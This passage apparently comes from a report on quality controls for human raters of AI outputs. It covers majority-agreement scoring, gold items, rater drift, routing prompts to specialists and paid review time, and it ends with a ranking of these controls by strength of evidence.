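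The trial is a warning for vendors that promote raters to reviewer, although its workers wrote questions, and harder questions aren't the same as more accurate ratings. Suppose a vendor with one reviewer for every 20 raters grows from 1,000 raters to 3,000. It needs 150 reviewers instead of 50, so at least two-thirds of its reviewers are new to the job, as are two-thirds of its raters. Some reviewers may have joined only weeks before the people they check.

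Reviewers should also rate an item before seeing the original rating. Otherwise, they may accept that rating as readily as crowd workers accepted GPT-4's suggested labels.

### When the majority is wrong

Vendors can avoid paying for expert review by scoring raters on how often they agree with the majority, but this penalises an expert who correctly disagrees with the other raters.

Suppose 80% of items are ordinary and 20% contain a convincing false claim. Suppose also that generalists are right on 90% of the ordinary items but only 20% of the misleading ones, while a specialist is right on 95% of both. If many generalists rate each item, the majority will be right on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones.

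| | Actual accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 76% | 88% |
| Specialist | 95% | 77% |

A vendor that removed everyone with less than 80% agreement would dismiss the specialist. It might then promote the generalists with the highest agreement to reviewer, and they would mark the specialist's replacement wrong too.

Asking raters to explain their choices helps only if a qualified person reads the explanations when raters disagree, as supervisors did in the POLLUX exam. Reviewing disagreements is a better use of an expert's time than checking items at random, but it can't uncover mistakes that raters agree on.

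### Retraining or removal

Removing low-scoring raters works well when they are guessing, but poorly when they are merely below average. Suppose half of a vendor's raters are 80% accurate and the other half are 70% accurate. If the vendor dismisses everyone who gets fewer than 38 of 50 gold items right, it loses nearly half its workforce, including some of its better raters. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, then falls back to about 76% once the vendor hires replacements with the same mix of accuracy as the original raters.

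A pass mark of 32 would remove about 97% of people who guess and almost none of the raters who are right 80% of the time. The vendor could then retrain those with middling scores. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, practice with feedback raised accuracy by only five points, but the training lasted only minutes. Retraining raters, unlike replacing them, also doesn't add newcomers to the workforce.

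Detecting a poor rater late is also expensive. By the time a rater has completed 50 gold items at two a day, they have rated 950 ordinary ones. A project that discards all of a failed rater's work, as *MultiProSE* did, would have to pay someone else to rate those items again.

### Changing standards

Experienced raters' standards can drift even if they remain careful. After months of reading better answers, a rater may give a 3 to an answer they would once have given a 4. This can make comparisons over time misleading. If raters become 0.2 points stricter while a model improves by 0.2 points, the model's average score stays the same.

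Organisations that run large exams have long had this problem with essay markers. They commonly mix essays with agreed scores into each marker's work, and senior markers rescore a sample. A marker whose scores differ too much from the agreed scores or the senior markers' scores has to stop marking and recalibrate. To compare results between years, this year's markers can also rescore some of last year's essays.

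AI developers could do the same by mixing answers from an older model into current work without identifying them. If raters give these unchanged answers lower scores than they did a year ago, the standard has changed.

Drift is much easier to detect in a group than in one person. Reliably noticing that a rater's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80% takes about 200 gold items before the change and 200 after. A rater who gets two a day needs 100 working days to complete each set. But 100 raters together complete 200 in a day, so a vendor could notice within days if accuracy fell across the whole group. To catch drift in individuals sooner, the vendor would need to add more gold items or have a senior rater review their work from time to time.

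### Routing, skipping and paid time

The controls above are mostly for finding bad ratings after they are made. Vendors can prevent some bad ratings by sending each item to someone able to judge it. Martynov and colleagues used a crowd panel to judge qualities such as excessive repetition. They used ten expert panels, in fields such as law, science and literature, to judge matters such as terminology and whether code worked.

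*PLLuM* assigned prompts on controversial or toxic subjects only to annotators with extra training in ethics and safety. This also protected other annotators from distressing material.

Routing prompts to raters who know the subject can raise accuracy without new hiring. Suppose 10% of prompts are medical and 10% of raters are doctors. Doctors rate 90% of medical prompts correctly, and the other raters 60%. If the vendor assigns prompts at random, 63% of the medical ratings will be right, compared with 90% if it sends all the medical prompts to doctors.

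But specialists may not be available when the work arrives. In POLLUX, 800 of the 2,100 prompts went to three AI models instead of seven because the experts on those panels were available only briefly. A growing vendor could face the same shortage if it finds generalists faster than specialists such as doctors.

Routing also depends on someone classifying the prompt correctly. A question about travel insurance may turn out to involve heart failure. Raters who can skip such a prompt can correct the classification. GlobalLogic's raters lost that safeguard for prompts outside their expertise. Raters need to be paid for the time they spend before skipping, or they will lose money by admitting they don't know. The vendor should also watch for people who skip only the long tasks.

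Even qualified raters need time. Experts in POLLUX spent an average of 3.1 minutes on each criterion and about 50 minutes on a whole answer. That comes to about $9 an answer at their pay of $10.73 an hour, and would be nearly $90 at the $105 an hour that Mercor reports. Paying for that time is expensive, but it removes the incentive to skip checks.

### Ranking the controls

This ranking orders the controls by the strength of the evidence that they improve accuracy. The order is a judgement because the studies measure different things. A control with weak evidence may still have a large effect.

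| Rank | Control | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training with practice and expert feedback | Many controlled studies of employee ratings | Few tests on AI outputs, with small gains from short training |
| 2 | Routing to specialists | Freitag and colleagues' comparison of professionals and crowd workers | The groups also differed in practice |
| 3 | Duplicate ratings | Probability theory and experiments with crowd labels | Doesn't correct shared mistakes |
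| 4 | Hidden gold items | Liu and colleagues' finding that people who passed were more accurate on other items | Only 90 raters, and obvious winners in the gold items |
| 5 | Paid time and tools for checking | Better reward models after thorough checks in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | One experiment, which also supplied AI assistants |
| 6 | Qualification tests | Higher agreement in Zhang and colleagues' screening | Accuracy not established |
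| 7 | Review by promoted raters | Failure of peer judgements in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* | The trial concerned writing questions |
| 8 | Estimating attentiveness from choices | Cai and Li's simulations | No real users |
| 9 | The right to skip | Raters' accounts and plausible reasoning | No experiment |

Letting raters skip unfamiliar prompts is last because nobody seems to have tested it, though a test would be cheap. A vendor could let a random half of its raters skip these prompts, send the skipped ones to specialists, and compare the two halves' final ratings with an expert answer key.
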